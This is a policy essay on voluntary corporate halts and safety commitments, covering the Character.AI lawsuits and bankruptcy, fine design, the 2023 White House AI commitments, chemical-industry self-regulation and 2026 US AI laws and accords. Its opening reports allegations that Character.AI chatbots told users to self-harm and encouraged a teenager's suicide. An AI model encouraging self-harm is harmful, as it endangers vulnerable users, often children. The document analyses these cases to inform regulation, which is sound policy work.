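Kentucky originally blacked out many of its allegations, then filed an unredacted version in October 2026. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reported that this version described chats from 2025. In March of that year, for example, a user emailed the company's help centre to say that a chatbot had told them to throw themselves off a bridge. If the email is genuine, it raises the question of what the company did in the eight months between the email and the halt. But the circumstances of the chats are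 unclear, and Kentucky did not give the ages of all the users.

Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and could not. One reporter's attempts are weak evidence that the company's newer safeguards work and no evidence about whether children were safe in 2025.

The halt also did not compensate families for earlier losses. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after a Character.AI chatbot allegedly encouraged him to. His mother sued in 2024. Horwitz reported that she settled in January 2026 with Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. Several other families also sued over suicides or self-harm, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

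Settling spares a family a trial, but then no jury decides whether the product was defective. Kentucky's suit could still lead to a ruling on that, although it appears to have produced none by early December. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state wants $2,000 for each wilful violation.

A penalty may be difficult to collect. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), and bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company. US law makes an exception for states enforcing their own regulations, but a state that wins money must still seek payment through the bankruptcy. If a court found 10,000 wilful violations, the penalty would be $20 million, and the company expects to raise only a little over $52 million from selling and licensing its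 assets. The two founders are also defendants, and the company's bankruptcy does not normally protect them.

The sale also made the halt less secure. Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states also objected to the sale of private chats. Giella reported that about 2.1 million of the accounts involved belonged to users registered as minors.

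On 2 December the company announced that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, would not receive the accounts or associated data of users under 18. The announcement, the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), does not attribute the exclusion to the states' objections. It describes the buyer as committed to high safety standards but mentions no binding promise to keep minors out of open-ended chats. The sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

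### Telling other companies where the line lies

A decision about past conduct can also guide companies that had no part in the case. The Online Safety Act requires a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, but a platform adding a chatbot may not know how much work that involves. If Ofcom explained why X's assessment had passed or failed, other platforms could compare their own assessments with it. A ruling in Kentucky could help makers of other companion chatbots understand when a court will treat such a product as defective.

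Regulators can give some guidance without finishing a case. On 9 September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Such a warning reaches the whole industry at once, whereas the Commission needed more than two and a half years to reach even preliminary findings on Meta's advertisements. But a warning reflects the regulator's reading of the law. In a decision, the regulator applies that reading to detailed facts, and the company has a reason to challenge any mistakes.

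New legislation can also make a ruling less necessary. The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in early December 2026, so companies no longer need a ruling in the Grok case to know that Europe forbids such tools. They might still need one to know whether a platform must include its chatbot in its risk reports. Vergnolle questioned whether adding new provisions was better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The argument for continuing a case to set a precedent is therefore strongest when the legal standard is vague and other companies face the same problem. It is much weaker when a new law has settled the question or when few other companies share the fault at issue.

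### Would penalties discourage companies from stopping?

Companies may object that if a regulator fines those that stop, others will have less reason to stop. That depends on whether stopping lowers the fine.

Suppose a practice earns a company £3 million a month, and a regulator will certainly fine it £5 million for each month the practice ran. After four months, the company has earned £12 million and owes £20 million. It ends up £8 million behind if it stops then, and £20 million behind if it continues for another six months. The company owes the fine for the first four months either way, so that fine gives it no reason to continue.

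If the regulator instead dropped the case as soon as the company stopped, the company would have an even stronger reason to stop after four months, but it would keep the whole £12 million.

The example depends on the fine being certain. If the company expected only an even chance of being fined, the expected fine would be £2.5 million a month, less than it earned, so continuing would be profitable. A fixed fine would also work badly, because once the company owed it, continuing would not increase it. The Digital Services Act partly avoids this problem by requiring the European Commission to consider a breach's duration, as well as its nature, gravity and recurrence. However, the fine cannot exceed 6% of worldwide annual turnover, so a company that has already reached that limit would not reduce its fine by stopping.

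The objection is much stronger when a halt would reveal a problem that nobody outside the company knew about. The EPA's penalty discounts for self-reporting are meant for that situation. Courts can also make stopping less risky by limiting its use as evidence. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, for example, a plaintiff cannot use a later safety measure to prove negligence or a product defect.

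Like X, Character.AI stopped too late to have a strong claim to a discount for self-reporting, since it announced its halt the year after Setzer's mother sued. Both companies' halts may still have prevented further harm, which is a reason for a smaller penalty.

Lowering a penalty is very different from dropping a case, because a regulator can't set a fair discount without first establishing what the company did, how long it continued and why it stopped. The resulting decision can help victims, guide other companies and count against the company if it repeats the breach. A regulator that drops the case before making findings gives up all of this to save time. That may be justified for a minor fault like the gap in X's age checks, where further investigation might add little. It is much harder to justify when many people have suffered serious harm and only the company knows how it happened.

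## Whether voluntary commitments make binding rules for the industry unnecessary

A decision against one company can guide its competitors, but only a general rule binds them. When lawmakers propose such a rule, companies often reply that they have already stopped the practice or promised to control it, so a law would only add costs. A US defendant who makes that argument in court has to prove it. Lawmakers have a different role from judges, so it isn't obvious that they should demand the same proof.

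### How lawmakers differ from judges

Federal judges must dismiss a moot case, but Congress and the state legislatures face no such limit. They can pass a law about a practice that every company has given up or that no company has started, though a voluntary halt may be a good reason not to.

A judge who asks whether a practice will return is predicting what one defendant will do, but a legislature has to consider everyone who could adopt the practice, including companies that promised nothing. Suppose 20 developers could offer a dangerous feature and 16 of them promise not to. Within a year, each of the 16 has a 10% chance of breaking its promise, and each of the other four has a 60% chance of offering the feature. On average, 1.6 of the companies that promised and 2.4 of the others would offer it, so more than half of the expected cases would remain even if every promise were kept.

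The promises help even less if a single release can cause the harm, as may be the case when a developer publishes a model's weights. The chance that all 16 companies keep their promises is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, and the chance that all 20 hold back is below 1%. These figures assume that the companies decide independently, but they watch each other, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent ones. This makes both a year without any breach and a year in which several companies break their promises more likely than they would be if the companies decided independently.

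Companies have a stronger argument about the burden of proof. A defendant bears that burden in a dispute over its own conduct, and if it fails to meet it, the case only continues. But a new law imposes duties on companies that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. It may cost small developers proportionally more than large ones, and it may stay in force after the technology has changed. Its supporters should therefore have to show that it would do more good than harm.

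Waiting is also less risky for a legislature than for a court in one respect, because lawmakers can return to a subject whenever they like, while a court that has dismissed a case must wait for someone to sue again. But a bill can take years to pass, and political support may be gone by then.

### What lawmakers can borrow from the courts

Much of the reasoning behind the voluntary cessation rule applies to lawmakers, though the rule itself does not. A company can stop a practice to defeat a bill, just as it can stop one to end a lawsuit. When seven AI companies made commitments at the White House in July 2023, the law firm Morrison Foerster's article *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* suggested that these might guide future regulation or might forestall it by making Congress feel less urgency. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, also thought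 the commitments could become a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.

If a bill fails because a company has voluntarily halted a practice, and the company then resumes it, the bill's supporters need new hearings and new votes. The company keeps whatever it earns in the meantime. It also holds most of the evidence about its own conduct, so lawmakers have as much reason as a judge to ask who can reverse the halt and whether anyone outside the company would notice.

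When a defendant voluntarily stops the conduct it is being sued over, US courts treat the case as moot only if it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. Legislators should not apply that standard to companies' voluntary commitments, because almost no practice would then escape legislation. It makes more sense to treat a commitment as evidence, and to give it more weight if companies have generally kept such commitments.

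### The companies' record on the 2023 commitments

Seven AI companies first made eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and labelling AI-made images. Eight more companies joined them in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Both the companies and the government presented the commitments as temporary. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House's announcement of the second group, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them "an important bridge to government action". President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

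Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies had promised to test their models but had not explained how the results would affect decisions to release them. On a literal reading, a company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, quoting the original wording for each. Two researchers independently scored every company on every criterion, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

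The average company met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored an average of 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. But the July group consisted of the six forum members and Inflection, which scored only 37%, so signing early may have mattered little in itself.

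| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half of the companies made no audio or image models |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the US government |
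| Testing for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every type of risk listed |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the criterion on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Protecting model weights was the weakest area under both of the averages Wang and colleagues give for it, and a developer cannot recall a stolen model. The averages differ because one company, Palantir, gets zero in their text and full marks in their table of results.

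Companies scored best on commitments they had other reasons to keep. A developer that wants customers will advertise what its model can do, whether or not it has promised the White House to report it. The labelling score also overstates compliance, because companies that made no audio or image models still received the points. Without the four labelling criteria, the overall average would fall from 53% to about 47%.

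### What the scores can miss

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises, because only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company could have kept the others without disclosing it. It may also have a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of how it protects its model weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, but pointed out that at least one company had met each of the security criteria, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more.

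High scores can mislead too, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some companies judged themselves even more generously. Salesforce counted its payments to people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

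The study also has no comparison group, so we cannot tell from it whether the companies would have acted differently without the commitments. It excludes anything a company adopted or abandoned after December 2024.

The study is therefore better evidence of what companies could show than of what they did. That still matters to lawmakers, who can't sensibly accept a company's promise in place of a law when neither they nor the public can check it. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role in the industry, and come with regular public reports. These changes would make broken promises easier to discover but would not penalize them.

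### Chemical companies that promised to improve

The chemical industry has a longer record of voluntary commitments, and their results have been measured. Its reputation collapsed in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main US trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets for reducing pollution and assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members said the approach had "no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

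King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care program with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the reports on toxic chemical releases that factories had to send to the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release. A facility that released more than this counted as a poor performer.

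Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members. They also polluted more, both because they worked in dirtier parts of the industry and because they released more pollution than similar facilities. This would make sense if the companies most exposed to public anger had the most to gain from joining.

Once in the programme, members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox instead looked at how companies changed after joining or leaving, they found no significant effect in either direction. They concluded that the programme had probably not helped members improve faster, but were more cautious about whether it had slowed them down.

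The whole industry's toxic releases, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half during the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at roughly the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn the attention of campaigners and officials to the companies outside it. If so, a voluntary programme can help an industry improve while shielding its own members from pressure.

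The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their releases more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier by comparison, and the statistical models explained only a small part of why some companies improved more than others. Responsible Care may also have helped with matters that the data did not cover, such as accidents.

King and Lenox contrasted the chemical industry with US nuclear power, where an earlier researcher had judged self-regulation highly successful. The nuclear industry's own body inspected plants, and a government regulator could punish companies that ignored the body's advice. The body twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and they competed less, so a plant that spent more on safety had less to lose.

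In 2002 an industry representative told Duke University's student newspaper that the chemical industry's association had replaced its programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside checks (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). One of the study's two researchers wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited their work with helping the programme. The article listed features that effective schemes tend to share, including pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on members, and a way to revise the rules.

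Like the early members of Responsible Care, AI companies often set their own thresholds and assess their own progress, and careless companies can damage the reputation of careful ones. But the chemical study was possible only because US law already made factories report what they released. There is no comparable public record of how AI developers test and protect their models, so it would be harder to identify companies that join a scheme and change nothing.

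### When companies follow through

Other companies do keep their promises to regulate themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when they do. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the same law as in Short and Toffel's work on companies that reported their own violations.

"Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic" found that companies were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

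These findings can be consistent even though close surveillance is itself a kind of pressure, because a company can know that inspectors visit the whole industry without anyone having threatened it in particular. Short and Toffel argued that the way regulators enforce the law can strengthen or weaken a company's own wish to comply. Another possible explanation is that companies that act before anyone threatens them were already more willing to improve.

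On either explanation, officials should be more careful about a halt that a company makes under threat. X restricted Grok's image editing after Ofcom contacted it, so this evidence would favour closer monitoring of X than of a developer that withdrew a similar feature unprompted. The finding about surveillance also undermines a common argument against regulation, although factories are very different from AI companies. If companies keep their promises better when a regulator is watching the industry, good conduct under supervision doesn't mean that supervision is unnecessary. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

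### A trial stage for law, or a way to delay it?

Voluntary measures can still improve laws, because companies can try out different methods and lawmakers can then require the ones that succeed. Wildeford argued in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025) that good rules are hard to write before anyone knows which precautions work. His example of a well-meant law that went wrong was the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews can delay clean energy projects for years. Airlines, by contrast, adopted many safety practices voluntarily before the government made them compulsory.

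AI safety policies began as voluntary commitments. Anthropic published one in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations promised to set limits on severe risks and potentially to halt development if they could not stay within those limits. California has since required large developers to publish such policies.

A voluntary practice can also gain legal force without new legislation. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and may look at what similar companies do. Wildeford pointed out that a precaution could become so common that a court would fault a developer for not taking it, even if the developer had never promised to. But a court would normally consider this only after someone had suffered harm.

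The non-profit Center for AI Safety argued against relying on promises in *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a newsletter article written after the Seoul summit. It accepted that company safety policies were useful as one layer of protection, but argued that companies could break them without serious consequences, that the pursuit of profit could erode even sincere intentions, and that campaigners were gaining less and less by asking for more promises. It wanted binding requirements, perhaps enforced partly through the companies that supply AI chips and computing power.

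A reader replied that a company that breaks a promise may look untrustworthy to its own staff, and that customers or shareholders may have a legal claim if it misled them. Large organisations also find it hard to disband a team or abandon a procedure once they have set it up. These deterrents are real, but Anthropic was willing to risk its staff's trust when it dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its policy.

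The disagreement is largely about timing. Wildeford also expected voluntary commitments to give way to binding rules, but he worried that the usual process might be too slow. Aviation had decades to develop standards, while AI systems can go from guessing at random on a task to outperforming people within two or three years. Lawmakers also often learn from disasters. A dam collapse in Pennsylvania killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law, but a large enough AI catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

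The argument for a trial period is strongest when the harm is limited and people can observe it early, as when a chatbot gives poor shopping advice. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon meets neither condition, although rules for it are also the hardest to write in advance.

### Why a company that stops alone may want a law

A company that has given up a risky practice can still benefit from a law against it, because it can lose customers to competitors that continue. Wildeford compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating.

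Suppose two developers can each offer a risky but popular feature. If both offer it, the public grows wary of AI products and each developer earns $10 million a quarter. If both stop, trust recovers and each earns $12 million. If only one stops, many of its customers move to the other. The table shows the first developer's quarterly earnings in millions of dollars.

| | Its rival offers the feature | Its rival stops |
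|---|---|---|
| It offers the feature | 10 | 16 |
| It stops | 4 | 12 |

Each company earns more by offering the feature, whatever its rival does, so both offer it and earn 10. Both would earn 12 if neither offered it. A law that bars both from offering it solves the problem.

Now suppose one company stops anyway, for reasons of conscience, and earns 4 while its rival earns 16. A law would raise the first company's earnings to 12 and cut its rival's to 12, so the two will probably give lawmakers opposite advice. Amodei's proposal for legislation to pace AI development, made while Anthropic was delaying its own next model, fits this pattern, though he may also believe the legislation would make people safer.

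The company's support is only weak evidence that the law is good. If both companies would earn only $9 million a quarter after stopping, they would be better off with no law and no halt, but the company that had already stopped would still gain $5 million a quarter from a law. Established companies can also benefit from rules that burden newcomers. If compliance costs $3 million a quarter, a company earning $12 million can afford it, but one earning $2 million would have to close. Lawmakers should therefore judge a rule by the harm it prevents, and may want to exempt small developers that pose little risk.

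Companies could instead agree to stop, but an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law. King and Lenox noted that antitrust rules often limit an association's power to punish its members. In September 2026, Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law left AI companies more room to cooperate on safety than the debate over whether they needed an antitrust waiver suggested. Even a lawful agreement would not bind a company that refused to join.

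### The White House accord of September 2026

The US approach still relies heavily on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the result as a continuation of self-regulation. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

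The accord's four parts are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. It also leaves room for federal legislation later, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

At first the companies had no deadlines. They agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

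- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The controls are partly meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

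This is an improvement on 2023 because the public can ask each company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. But as Stan pointed out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also set their own minimum standards, so a company could pass an audit against a standard that was too low. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

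The research on other industries gives some support to both views. Outside auditors, which the early version of Responsible Care lacked, could make the accord more effective. But successful schemes have usually had a credible threat behind them. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Companies that believe him have less to fear from missing a deadline.

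### Voluntary access, or a licence in practice?

The same administration has also used compulsion. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

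An October 2026 analysis published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice. The government can reply that no law requires developers to get permission before a release. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic has good reason to treat a request as a requirement, even if it could legally refuse. OpenAI's limited release is therefore hard to classify as a voluntary halt.

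Such pressure may prevent a dangerous release, but it doesn't give other developers a rule to follow. In early November The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell what the government looks for or whether it treats companies alike.

### Laws that make companies keep their own promises

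California has gone furthest in making companies' promises binding. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased model weights, where the White House signatories had shown the least evidence of keeping their commitments. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.

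SB 53 requires large developers to write a framework, even if they had promised nothing before, but it leaves much of the content to them. A company that promises to test its models "regularly" will find it much easier to comply than one that promises to test them every three months. The law may therefore encourage vague promises unless officials insist on detail.

A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could still drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in version 3.0 of its framework. The law requires the company to keep the promise until it makes that change, and forbids it to change the text secretly. For a very large developer, a $1 million penalty may also be much less than the cost of delaying a model.

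New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of advanced AI with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of complying, but a small company could still build or release something dangerous.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The White House accord should provide auditors about a year earlier, which is an advantage of a voluntary measure. But a company that disliked its auditor's findings could leave the accord, whereas Illinois would still require an audit the following year.

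Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) described three main proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
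- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models cause to others.

Requiring approval before release would go well beyond enforcing promises, because a developer would have to satisfy the regulator regardless of what it had promised. It would also be the hardest of these measures to justify if officials cannot yet tell safe models from dangerous ones. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

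The 2023 commitments state that they end when regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The state laws now cover some of these issues, including public reporting and the protection of model weights, but SB 53 does not require companies to fund research on society's greatest challenges or to share safety findings with competitors. The commitments do not specify who decides when the new rules cover enough, so a company could argue that its promises have already lapsed.
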